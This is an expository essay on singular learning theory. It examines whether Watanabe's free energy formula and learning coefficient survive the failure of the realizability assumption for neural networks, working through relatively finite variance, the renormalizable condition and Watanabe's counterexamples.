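# Does singular learning theory's realizability assumption fail for real neural networks?

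## What realizability means and why it looks false for neural networks

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology built most of the theory from the late 1990s on, using tools from algebraic geometry. Since about 2020, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others have applied it to deep learning to try to explain why trained networks generalize and how structure forms inside them.

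The theory's best-known theorems originally assumed realizability, which means that some setting of the model's parameters exactly reproduces the process that generated the data. Hardly anyone believes this is true of a network trained on text or photographs, but it isn't obvious how much that matters.

### The setting

Data points X_1, ..., X_n are drawn independently from an unknown probability density q(x), the true distribution. A model is a family of densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional vectors. For a neural network, w is the list of all its weights. Before seeing the data, the modeler also chooses a prior φ(w), a density over the parameters. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w) times the product of the p(X_i|w), and so raises the density of parameters that give the observed data a high probability. The model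 may not suit the data, so Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, asks for a theory that holds for any combination of true distribution, model and prior.

The expected loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over data from q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the model at w is the average of log q(x) − log p(x|w); it is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The two quantities differ by a constant:

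L(w) = S + KL(q‖p_w),

where S is the entropy of q, the randomness in the data that no model can remove. So L(w) never falls below S, and it equals S only at a parameter that reproduces q.

W0 is the set of optimal parameters, those that minimize the expected loss L(w) over the model, and w0 is any one of them. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w0). It is zero on W0 by definition, whether or not any parameter in W0 matches the true distribution.

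### Two separate distinctions

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls the true distribution q realizable by the model if the optimal parameters reproduce it, and unrealizable otherwise. He calls q regular for the model if the set of optimal parameters W0 is a single point and the Hessian of the loss L (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, which means that the loss curves upward in every direction, and singular otherwise. Unlike realizability, which depends on how low the loss gets, regularity depends on the shape of the loss around its minimum.

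Two small models and two truths give every combination. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let y be a function of x plus standard Gaussian noise. The divergence is half the mean squared gap between the true curve and the model's curve. One model is the line y = ax, and the other is a network with one hidden unit, y = a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function through the origin. One truth is the zero function, so y is pure noise, and the other is the parabola y = x².

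When the true function is zero, the line's divergence is a²/6. When the true function is the parabola, the divergence is 1/10 + a²/6. The parabola takes the same value at x and −x while the line changes sign, so their product averages to zero and the best line is flat. Because tanh also changes sign, replacing the zero function with the parabola only adds 1/10 to the network's divergence.

| | Truth y = 0 | Truth y = x² |
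|---|---|---|
| Line y = ax | Realizable and regular; W0 is the point a = 0 | Unrealizable and regular; W0 is the point a = 0 |
| Network y = a·tanh(bx) | Realizable and singular; W0 is the two axes a = 0 and b = 0 | Unrealizable and singular; W0 is the same two axes |

The network's output vanishes whenever either weight does, which is why its optimal set is a cross rather than a point.

On these definitions, "singular" describes a truth and a model together. If we restrict the same network to positive a and b and fit it to y = tanh(x), W0 shrinks to the single point (1, 1) with a proper bowl around it. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, follow an older convention in which the word describes the model alone, so a neural network is singular whatever the data. One result in favor of that convention comes from Wei and Lau (2023), who plotted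 the posterior of a two-weight tanh network in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*. The truth was away from the crossing point, yet after 5,000 data points the posterior still looked nothing like the Gaussian of the regular theory.

### The free energy formula

The free energy F_n is minus the log of the probability density that the model and prior together gave to the n data points:

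F_n = −log ∫ p(X_1|w) ··· p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw.

Statisticians use it to compare models, and lower is better. Watanabe's central theorem gives its behaviour for large n:

F_n ≈ nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

Here L_n(w0) is the average loss of an optimal parameter on the sample, so the term nL_n(w0) measures fit and grows in proportion to n. If the truth is realizable, this term equals the total loss of q itself on the same data. If not, the misfit adds to it, by n/10 on average for the parabola.

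The remaining terms are the cost of not knowing w0 in advance. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the regular case through volume. After n data points the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), the prior volume of that ball is about n^(−d/2), and minus the log of this volume is (d/2) log n. That is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and which adds half a log n for every parameter. In a singular model the bottom is no bowl. The prior volume of the parameters with excess loss below ε shrinks like

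ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

and setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the log gives both correction terms at once. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that near-optimal parameters are plentiful.

The same λ appears in the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on new data, which *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) gives as L(w0) plus roughly λ/n.

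### Computing λ by hand

Take a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 for each parameter.

For K = a², the excess loss is below ε when |a| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). So m = 1 and λ = 1/2, which is d/2 for one parameter. Constants such as the 1/6 in the line example do not affect the exponent.

For K = a⁴ the interval is |a| ≤ ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. The model y = a²x fitted to the zero function behaves this way. It has a single optimal point, but the second derivative of K is zero there, so the model is still singular. BIC's penalty is twice as large as it should be.

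For K = a²b², the condition K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ ε^(1/2). The part of the square that satisfies it has area 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithmic factor gives m = 2. The excess loss of the tanh network is a²b² times a positive factor, so Wei and Lau get the same values for it. With a million data points, BIC would add 13.8 to the free energy of this two-parameter model, while the singular formula adds 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3.

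λ and m are easy to compute when K is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the prior density, in the same coordinates, behaves like a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. Most loss functions are not such products, but a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees changes of variables that bring them into this form. One of Watanabe's examples is K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c by a new variable t through c = ab(bt − 1) turns K into a²b⁴(t² + 1) and multiplies volume by |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1+1)/2 = 1 and b gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. The other coordinate patches give nothing smaller, so λ = 3/4, compared with d/2 = 3/2.

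The gap can be much wider. For a tanh network with H hidden units fitted to the zero function, Wei and Lau quote a formula by Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe: λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2), where i is the largest whole number with i² ≤ H. With 100 hidden units, the network has 200 weights, so BIC's coefficient would be 100, but λ is 5.

### The objection

A λ of 5 instead of 100 is the sort of result that attracts deep learning researchers to the theory, but it depends on the network being able to represent the true distribution exactly. Levine's exposition still adopts this assumption, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) lists it as Assumption 1. Murfet and colleagues call it "critical to standard results in singular learning theory".

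Realizability is surely false for real data. Text and images come from people, cameras and the physical world, while a network with d weights covers at most a d-dimensional family of distributions inside a vastly larger space. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the true distribution lay exactly on that family. Networks can fail to represent even much simpler targets exactly. *Deep lifts* (2026) uses the example of a function that takes one value on one side of a plane and another value on the other. A network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise) computes a continuous function, so close to the plane it must miss by at least half the jump, however large the network is. The theory's proponents acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. Watanabe starts from the statisticians' maxim that "all models are wrong", and Hoogland, replying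 to a reader of the post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, calls realizability "not very realistic".

So the set of true parameters, those with p(x|w) = q(x), is empty. Levine and Murfet and colleagues define λ using the divergence from the truth near points where it is zero. Without such points, λ is undefined and the theorems describe the geometry of an empty set. In the parabola example, the divergence never drops below 1/10, so for any smaller ε, the volume of parameters with divergence below ε is zero and has no exponent to measure.

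Measuring from the best parameter instead of from the truth, as the excess loss K(w) already does, gives W0 some members. But a critic can still object, using some of Watanabe's own numbers. Watanabe's 2012 paper includes an experiment with linear networks that have six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units, fitted to a truth that needs exactly three hidden units. Every such network has some redundancy, since rescaling one layer and undoing it in the next leaves the network's function unchanged. The table compares λ with H(12 − H)/2, which is half the number of parameters that remain after removing this redundancy. The estimates are averages over 100 samples of 500 data points each.

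| Hidden units H | Truth realizable? | Half the non-redundant parameters | λ in theory | λ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | no | 10 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | yes | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | yes | 16 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | yes | 17.5 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | yes | 18 | 17 | 16.53 |

λ drops below the plain parameter count only from H = 4 on, where the network has more units than the truth needs. A language model is arguably always in the position of H = 1 or H = 2: the world has more structure than the network can hold, and every unit has work to do. If that is right, the big savings come from toy truths, and a realistic network might show little beyond its built-in redundancy. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the tanh network fitted to the parabola is also too small for its truth and still has the whole cross as its optimal set.

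### A false assumption and a failed theorem

The objection starts from the claim that no setting of a network's weights reproduces the distribution of real data, which Watanabe and Hoogland grant. It then concludes that the free energy formula, and whatever else people derive from λ, fails for networks. This doesn't follow, because realizability is just one hypothesis from which the formula can be proved, and the formula could still hold without it.

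The assumption is false in two of the table's examples, H = 1 and H = 2 hidden units, yet the estimates still match the theoretical λ. The misfit appears in the nL_n(w0) term, as the formula predicts. Watanabe's estimate of the free energy, measured relative to the true distribution's score, averaged about 17,900 for one hidden unit and 3,089 for two, compared with 71 for three.

Watanabe proves that the formula holds under a weaker condition than realizability, called relatively finite variance, which limits how much the loss differences between parameters fluctuate from one data point to the next. Realizability guarantees this condition, but some unrealizable truths violate it. In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, Watanabe (2010) surveyed the then existing proofs, which covered truths that were realizable and regular, realizable and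 singular, or unrealizable and regular. They did not cover the unrealizable and singular case, which is the one that applies to a network trained on real data.

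## The case that the theory does not need realizability

Watanabe's reply starts from the view that models are usually false. Watanabe writes for a modeler who knows that the model and the prior are "fictional candidates" and wants to judge them from a wider standpoint. Watanabe's web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty* contrasts this attitude with an older Bayesianism, from the 1920s to 1950s, that required people to believe their model before they saw any data. That older setting was a "small world", whereas in a "large world" the model and the truth may differ, and agreement is a special case.

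Watanabe even argues that anyone who writes down a model and a prior has already accepted the large world, in which the data come from an unknown distribution q. A model with a prior implies that the order of the data points doesn't matter. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such data behave like independent draws from some q, which is itself drawn at random from a pool of distributions. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because for someone who takes their own prior literally, the theorem's q always belongs to the model. But the theory's mathematics doesn't depend on this argument.

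### Measuring from the best parameter

When no parameter reproduces q, Watanabe defines λ from the excess loss K(w) instead of the divergence from the truth. If the parameter set W is compact (closed and bounded) and L is continuous, L has a minimum, so W0 is not empty. If L is also analytic, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series, then Hironaka's theorem applies to K as it did to the divergence. So λ and m exist however badly the model fits. For the tanh network fitted to the parabola, λ is 1/2 and m is 2, the same as for the network fitted to the zero function.

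That settles whether λ exists, but not whether the free energy formula holds with this λ. The free energy depends on the sample, through the average K_n(w) of the log density ratios f(X_i,w):

F_n = nL_n(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

If K_n were equal to its mean K, the integral would be roughly the prior volume of the parameters with K below 1/n, and the formula would follow from geometry alone. But nK_n also has noise, with standard deviation √n times that of f. At the parameters that contribute most to the integral, K is about 1/n, so nK is about 1. The noise there stays at about 1 or below only if the variance of f is at most about 1/n, which means at most a constant times K.

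This is what relatively finite variance requires. There must be a constant c0 such that, for every w in W,

E[f(X,w)²] ≤ c0·K(w).

(The 2024 review writes the condition as E[f] ≥ c0·E[f²], which is equivalent, with 1/c0 in place of c0.) The definition uses the mean square of f instead of its variance, but the two differ only by K², which on a compact set is at most a constant times K. So as w's expected loss approaches the optimum's, the standard deviation of f must shrink at least as fast as √K.

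The earlier small models illustrate this. For the line y = ax, f is a²x²/2 − axy. When the true function is zero, f has mean a²/6 and mean square a²/3 + a⁴/20, so the ratio of mean square to mean is 2 + 0.3a². When the true function is the parabola, the ratio rises to about 2.9 + 0.3a², because the misfit adds to the scatter of y, but it still stays bounded as a approaches zero, as it does in the first case.

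The tanh network fitted to the parabola is the important case because it is both unrealizable and singular. Its output is h = a·tanh(bx), with a and b between −1 and 1, so f = h²/2 − hy and K = E[h²]/2. Squaring f gives h⁴/4 − h³y + h²y². The middle term averages to zero by symmetry, y² averages at most 2 for any given x, and h² is never above 0.58. So E[f²] is at most 2.15·E[h²], which is 4.3·K, and the condition holds with c0 = 4.3. The noise therefore behaves as the formula requires, even though no setting of this network comes close to the truth.

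### Truths that guarantee the condition

On a compact W, the condition can fail only near W0. Outside any neighborhood of W0, K is bounded below by a positive number and, if E[f²] is continuous in w, E[f²] is bounded above, so the condition holds there for a large enough c0.

Regular truths satisfy the condition whether or not the model can represent them. Near the single optimal point w0, the positive definite Hessian makes K at least a constant times |w − w0|². Since f is zero at w0, it grows at most linearly from there if its derivatives are well behaved, so E[f²] is at most another constant times |w − w0|². Therefore E[f²] is at most c0 times K, where c0 is the second constant divided by the first.

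Realizable truths satisfy it for a different reason, which Watanabe gave in 2010. If p(x|w0) = q(x), then e^(−f) is p(x|w)/q(x), and its mean under q is 1 because p(x|w) integrates to 1. So we can add e^(−f) − 1 inside the expectation without changing its value:

K(w) = E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

For t between −1 and 1, the function t + e^(−t) − 1 is at least t²/e. So if f stays in that range near W0, E[f²] is at most e·K there. A wider bounded range only changes the constant. If f is unbounded, the proof needs an extra integrability condition, because the function grows only linearly for large positive t. The argument fails for an unrealizable truth because the mean of e^(−f) under q need not be 1.

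Conversely, relatively finite variance implies an essentially unique optimum. Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove this in one line in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. At any optimal w we have K(w) = 0, so the condition forces E[f²] = 0, and then p(x|w) = p(x|w0) except on a set of x with probability zero under q. W0 can therefore be arbitrarily large and singular, provided that all of its members give the same predictions. The cross of the tanh network meets this requirement because every point on it gives the zero function. Swapping two hidden units of a network is also allowed, because it changes the weights but not the function. But relatively finite variance fails if two different functions tie for the lowest loss.

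None of this covers true distributions that are both unrealizable and singular. The tanh network shows that the condition can hold for them, though Watanabe says it does not hold in general.

### The renormalizable condition

In 2010 Watanabe stated the requirement in another form, which makes it easier to see what an unrealizable truth has to do. Let p0 be the single distribution that all optimal parameters share. The pair of truth and model is renormalizable if, for some constant A > 0 and all w close enough to W0,

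K(w) ≥ A·KL(p0‖p_w).

The left side measures how much worse w's predictions do on real data than the best ones, and the right side measures how different the two sets of predictions are. The condition therefore rules out directions in which the predictions change a lot while the loss hardly changes. If the truth is realizable, p0 is q and the two sides are equal with A = 1. They are also equal for the tanh network fitted to the parabola, where both are E[h²]/2. The part of the truth that the network misses is uncorrelated with every function the network can compute, so it doesn't affect how much the loss changes as w moves away from the optimum.

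The term "renormalizable" comes from physics, where it describes a system in which some rescaling reveals a universal law. Here the rescaling multiplies the unnormalized posterior by n^λ/(log n)^(m−1), and the result approaches a limiting form as n grows.

The 2010 condition and relatively finite variance are similar but not identical. Applying the inequality for t + e^(−t) − 1 to KL(p0‖p_w) bounds the mean square of f under p0, while relatively finite variance uses the mean under the true distribution q. If f is bounded and q/p0 stays between two positive constants, each condition implies the other near W0. Without such bounds, one has to verify the specific condition that a theorem assumes.

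### Where the proof uses the condition

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, sets the proof out most plainly. It starts by putting the noise in standard units. For w outside W0, let

ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) Σ (K(w) − f(X_i,w)) / √K(w),

so that nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w))·ξ_n(w). Relatively finite variance keeps the variance of ξ_n below c0. On W0 itself, though, the definition gives 0/0, and the limit can depend on the direction of approach. Even for the line y = ax, ξ_n flips its sign as a passes through zero.

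In the coordinates u from Hironaka's theorem, K is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j), or u^(2k) for short, and the condition reads E[f²] ≤ c0·u^(2k). Since f is analytic, near u_j = 0 it begins with some power of u_j. If that power were lower than k_j, f² would shrink more slowly than u^(2k) and violate the inequality. So u^k divides f:

f(x,u) = u^k·a(x,u),

where a(x,u) is again analytic. For the tanh network, u^k is ab times a positive factor. We can divide f = h²/2 − hy by ab because tanh(bx)/b has a perfectly good limit at b = 0, namely x. At the crossing point the quotient is −xy. Dividing by ab, which carries a sign, also removes the flip that dividing by √K produced.

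The mean of a(X,u) is u^k, since the mean of f is u^(2k). The loss on the sample becomes

nK_n = n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u), with ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − a(X_i,u)).

The new ξ_n is also well defined on W0. By a central limit theorem for random functions, it converges to a Gaussian process ξ(u), a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The convergence is uniform in u, so the largest value of |ξ_n| does not grow with n.

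The last step is to set t = n·u^(2k). The exponent in the free energy integral becomes −t + √t·ξ_n(u) where u^k is positive and −t − √t·ξ_n(u) where it is negative, so it depends on n only through the bounded noise. The remaining dependence on n comes from the prior volume of the parameters with n·u^(2k) near t, which is proportional to (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ. Minus the log of this volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, and the rest of the integral gives the bounded random term. If u^k did not divide f, the noise could grow with n at parameters where nK is about 1, and this argument would not rule out a change in the log n term.

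The misfit does change the variance of the noise, ξ_n. Watanabe shows that this variance is 2 everywhere on W0 when the truth is realizable. For the tanh network fitted to the parabola, it is 20/7 (about 2.9) at the crossing. This changes the bounded term but not λ or m. It also affects how far the training loss falls below the loss on new data. By Watanabe's formulas, that gap averages 1/n for the line fitted to the zero function and 10/(7n) for the line fitted to the parabola.

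The theorem needs less than realizability, but it is not quite as general as Watanabe wanted. Watanabe introduces the final form of the loss as one that holds "for an arbitrary triple" of truth, model and prior, but the same paper covers only triples with relatively finite variance.

### Minima that are not global

Training rarely takes a network to the best parameters it has, so researchers usually want a formula for the region around some other minimum. In the 2024 review, Watanabe derives one for an unrealizable truth. Split the prior into finitely many pieces, each concentrated on one region of W. Let w_k be the parameter with the lowest expected loss in region k, and λ_k the learning coefficient there. Each region has its own free energy, nL(w_k) + λ_k log n plus smaller terms. The integral over W is the sum of the integrals over the regions, and minus the log of a sum of R positive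 numbers is at most log R below the smallest of their separate values. Therefore

F_n = min over k of { nL(w_k) + λ_k log n } + O(log log n).

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e to the minus its free energy, so the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient lower by 5. Their free energies are equal when n/log n = 500, at about 4,170 data points. The posterior prefers the simpler, less accurate region until the data passes that size, then jumps to the more accurate one.

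On the web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty*, Watanabe argues that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network, whose parameter space contains many smaller models, and that learning consists of jumps from one singularity to another. A network might therefore need all its units in the limit of infinite data, yet spend all of its actual training in regions where some of them are idle. This gives Watanabe an answer to the worry that a realistic network is too small to represent the true distribution and so has little degeneracy.

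However, the derivation uses the expected loss L, while a claim about a particular sample needs the sample loss L_n. Parameters in different regions give different predictions, so the difference between their total losses has noise of order √n, which eventually outgrows log n. In the example, if the loss difference varies by 0.1 from one data point to the next, the noise at the crossover is about 6.5, compared with a complexity difference of about 42. The jump still happens, but its timing varies between samples.

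The other concerns relatively finite variance itself, which the derivation does not restate for each region. A region around a minimum that is not global never contains the truth, even if the network can represent the truth exactly elsewhere, so the lemma for realizable truths does not apply there. Unless the minimum is regular, someone has to check the condition in that region, with f measured from w_k. Assuming realizability would therefore not have been enough for the intermediate stages of training.

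### Two extensions from 2026

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, faced the same problem when they extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They replace the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best expected return minus the expected return of policy w. They estimate the regret from n recorded episodes. Other policies may have produced those episodes, so they weight each one by its probability under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The resulting free energy again has a λ log n term.

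Their main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. This holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. From this assumption, they prove that an analogue of relatively finite variance holds at every global minimum. An optimal policy has an average regret of zero, so if no episode has negative regret, every episode it produces has zero regret. The mean square of a nonnegative quantity is at most its maximum times its mean, so with bounded weights the noise near the optimum shrinks along with the regret. Containing an optimal policy plays much the same role here as realizability does for prediction.

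At other minima Elliott and colleagues have to assume the analogue, and they state that for degenerate ones it "must be verified". Their experiments do not verify it. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese on a small grid, and saw the regret fall in steps while the estimated local learning coefficient rose. But their estimator targets the geometry of G itself, and the formula holds without the condition when G replaces its noisy estimate. The experiments therefore support their picture of how agents learn, but do not show that the noise meets the condition.

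Troiani and Murfet use the condition to connect λ with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a binary string the total weight of all programs whose output begins with it, where a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). For any Bayesian model that meets certain computability requirements, they construct one program that samples from the prior more and more finely as it writes its output. The probability that this program produces a given string matches the model's probability to within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2. So −log M is at most the free energy plus a constant for every string, whatever process generated it.

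Relatively finite variance is used only at the end, together with Watanabe's other technical conditions, to replace the free energy with its formula. This replacement makes λ the coefficient of log n in an upper bound on −log M.

The construction was inspired by a 2025 data-compression scheme by Einar Urdshals and colleagues, whose main theorem covered only realizable truths. The new bound also covers unrealizable truths that satisfy the condition.

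## The case that the weaker condition can fail too

In the abstract of a 2012 paper, Watanabe says that the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, a new estimate of the free energy, works even if the truth is both unrealizable and singular. But Watanabe assumes relatively finite variance throughout the proofs, and remarks beneath the assumptions that this condition "is not satisfied in general" for such truths. The objection ascribes truths of this kind to neural networks.

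Watanabe published a counterexample in 2010 in which the best fit is unique but the noise around it is too large. He and Shuya Nagayasu published another in 2020 in which two different fits tie for the lowest loss.

### One best fit, too much noise

In the 2010 example, the true distribution is a standard Gaussian in the plane, centered at the origin. The model is a Gaussian of the same shape centered at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), where a is the only parameter. The divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centers, so here it is (1 + a⁴)/2. It is smallest at a = 0, where the model's center is (0, 1), and the excess loss is K = a⁴/2.

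Near (0, 1) the curve hugs the unit circle around the true center, so sliding along it barely changes the loss. The predictions do change, though, because the model's center really moves. For a data point (x, y), the log density ratio is

f = −ax − h(a)y + a⁴/2, with h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1 ≈ −a²/2.

Its mean is a⁴/2, but its mean square is about a², from the first term. The ratio of mean square to mean is about 2/a², which is 200 at a = 0.1 and grows without limit as a approaches zero, so no constant c0 can satisfy the condition.

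The geometry of K alone gives λ = 1/4. The usual formula would therefore add λ log n to the free energy, which is 1.7 for a thousand data points and 3.5 for a million. To see what happens instead, write the sample version of the excess loss as Watanabe does:

nK_n = na⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ₁ − √n·h(a)·ξ₂,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent standard normal variables, equal to √n times the sample averages of x and y. The first two terms balance when a is about n^(−1/6), and both are then of order n^(1/3). The third is only of order n^(1/6) and averages to zero. Minimizing the first two gives a³ = ξ₁/(2√n), and a minimum of

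−(3/4)·2^(−1/3)·|ξ₁|^(4/3)·n^(1/3).

The average of |ξ₁|^(4/3) is about 0.83, so the free energy falls by about 0.49·n^(1/3) on average. This is a drop of 4.9 for a thousand data points and 49 for a million, much larger than the λ log n term. The coefficient of log n is also wrong, because the posterior concentrates around the minimizing a with a width of order n^(−1/3), which adds (1/3) log n instead of (1/4) log n.

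Watanabe finds that the losses differ from L(w0) by order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, which agrees with this calculation. The constant printed in the paper omits a factor of 2^(−4/3). With that factor restored, the expected loss of Bayesian prediction is about L(w0) − 0.165·n^(−2/3), which is lower than the loss of the best parameter in the model. This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over a stretch of the curve, the curve bends around the truth, and the average of points on an arc lies inside the arc.

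Another of Watanabe's results still holds here. The average loss on new data equals, to leading order, the training loss plus a correction computed from how much the log probabilities vary across the posterior. So one can still estimate the loss on new data from the sample, although the terms no longer shrink at the rate given by λ.

### Two best fits

*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives an example closer to a neural network. The input x is uniform between −2 and 2. The true function is a trapezoid that rises from 0 to 1 on the left, stays at 1 in the middle, and falls back to 0 on the right. The model is a single sigmoid unit, σ(ax + b), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as ax + b increases.

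One sigmoid can follow only one of the trapezoid's two slopes. With (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) it follows the left slope and misses the right one, and with (−5.13, 7.71) it does the reverse. Because the trapezoid is symmetric, both settings have the same expected loss. Each is an ordinary quadratic minimum with λ = 1, so the condition would hold if either were the only minimum. It fails because the two minima have equal loss but give different predictions.

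On any particular sample, one of the fits does better by luck. The difference between their total losses has a standard deviation of order √n, and the free energy follows the luckier one. Its average is therefore

nL(w0) − μ√n + λ log n + a bounded term.

For two fits, μ = √(V/2π), where V is the variance, over data points, of the difference between their log probabilities.

Nagayasu and Watanabe simulated data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. They used sample sizes from 100 to 600, with 10,000 data sets at the smallest size and 60,000 at the largest, and computed the free energy by summing over a grid of parameters. The difference between theory and simulation stayed roughly constant as n grew, as a bounded term should. This is a fairly sharp test even though n grows only sixfold. Their formula gives V ≈ 20 and μ ≈ 1.8 for this example, so the √n term goes from about −18 to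 −43 while log n rises only from 4.6 to 6.4. The prior printed for a covers only positive values, which is probably a misprint, because it would exclude one of the two fits and remove the √n term.

They derive an expected loss of L(w0) − μ/(2√n) for Bayesian prediction, which is again lower than the best parameter's. They explain this by the posterior's ability to select whichever fit is nearer to the data. That can't be the whole explanation, since both fits have the same loss on new data. The gain has to come from samples that don't clearly favor either fit, which are a fraction of order 1/√n of all samples. On these, the posterior mixes the two fits, and the mixture covers both slopes of the trapezoid.

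Nagayasu and Watanabe predict that the free energy can change by at most order √n. This is plausible because the noise in nK_n is also at most of order √n on a compact parameter set. If they are right, the free energy per data point still converges to L(w0), and the failure invalidates only the complexity term.

### Moving the truth a little

Both examples depend on a coincidence. The 2010 curve matches a circle around the truth to third order, and the 2020 trapezoid is exactly symmetric. Neither paper covers what happens when these conditions hold only approximately, but the calculation is short.

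Take the 2010 model and move the center of the truth from the origin to (0, ε). The excess loss relative to a = 0 becomes

K = a⁴/2 − εh(a) ≈ εa²/2 + a⁴/2,

while the mean square of f is still about a². If ε is positive, the new quadratic term restores the condition, with c0 ≈ 2/ε. The truth is now regular, with λ = 1/2. If ε is negative, a = 0 is no longer the best parameter. The loss has two minima near a = ±√(|ε|/2), with different predictions, as in the trapezoid example. So the 2010 example sits on the boundary between truths with one best fit and truths with two.

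The theorem holds when ε is small and positive, but it may not be useful. The quadratic term dominates only when the typical a, about 1/(ε√n), is small enough for a² to be well below ε. This requires n to be well above 1/ε³, which is a thousand for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.01. Below that size, the free energy behaves as if the condition failed. Above it, the n^(1/3) term stops growing, but a bounded term that averages −1/(2ε) remains. For ε = 0.01 this average is −50, and (1/2) log n doesn't reach 50 until n is e^100.

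The tie between the two sigmoids breaks in a similar way. Suppose the trapezoid is slightly lopsided, so that one fit has an expected loss lower by δ. Its advantage over n data points is nδ, and the noise is √(nV), so the better fit reliably has the lower total loss only when n is well above V/δ². With V = 20 and δ = 0.01, V/δ² is 200,000.

Exact failure, where c0 is infinite, is therefore a rare accident in these examples. But near failure, where c0 is finite but enormous, is not rare, and at a realistic sample size it can look the same as exact failure.

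### What the condition means for squared error

The same picture carries over to any model that predicts y with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Let g₀ be the best function the model can compute and g_w the function at w. Write d = g_w − g₀ for the difference between them, and r for the residual, which is the true function minus g₀. Then

f = d²/2 − rd − (noise)·d, and K = ½‖d‖² − ⟨r, d⟩,

where ‖d‖² is the average of d² over the inputs and ⟨r, d⟩ is the average of the product. The noise term alone makes the mean square of f at least ‖d‖², and if all the functions are bounded, the mean square is at most a constant times ‖d‖². So relatively finite variance holds exactly when K is at least some fixed positive fraction of ‖d‖².

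Since g₀ is the best fit, the overlap ⟨r, d⟩ cannot exceed ½‖d‖². The condition fails only if the overlap cancels that term completely or comes arbitrarily close. *Extending the scope of the small-ball method* (2017) uses the same decomposition, and its constant B measures how much of the squared distance remains after the cancellation. In the 2010 example, the residual points from (0, 1) to the origin, and its overlap with the displacement and half the squared displacement are both about a²/2. For the tanh network fitted to the parabola, the overlap is zero, which is why that truth caused no problems.

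This form gives two guarantees that don't assume realizability. If the class of functions is convex, every point on the segment from g₀ to g_w is in the class. Moving a small fraction t along the segment changes the loss by ½t²‖d‖² − t⟨r, d⟩. This change can't be negative because g₀ has the lowest loss in the class, so ⟨r, d⟩ is at most zero and K is at least ½‖d‖². Linear regression with bounded functions therefore satisfies the condition however badly it fits.

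The other guarantee concerns curvature. Suppose that near g₀ the class is a smooth surface with radius of curvature at least ρ. The residual is perpendicular to the surface, and the surface bends toward it by at most about ‖d‖²/(2ρ). The overlap is then at most ‖r‖·‖d‖²/(2ρ), which leaves

K ≥ ½(1 − ‖r‖/ρ)‖d‖², approximately.

So the condition holds near g₀ if the residual is shorter than the radius of curvature. In the 2010 example, the radius is 1 and the residual has length 1 − ε, which recovers the quadratic term εa²/2. A model that comes close to the truth has a short residual, so a good fit helps satisfy the condition even when it isn't exact. But this result is local, and a function far from g₀ could still fit the truth as well as g₀ does.

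Both guarantees apply only partly to neural networks. Their function classes are not convex. For example, the average of the two sigmoids fits the trapezoid better than either one, but a single unit can't compute it. The classes are also not smooth everywhere. Where a hidden unit's output weight is zero, changing that weight can move the network's function in many different directions, and no single radius of curvature describes the surface.

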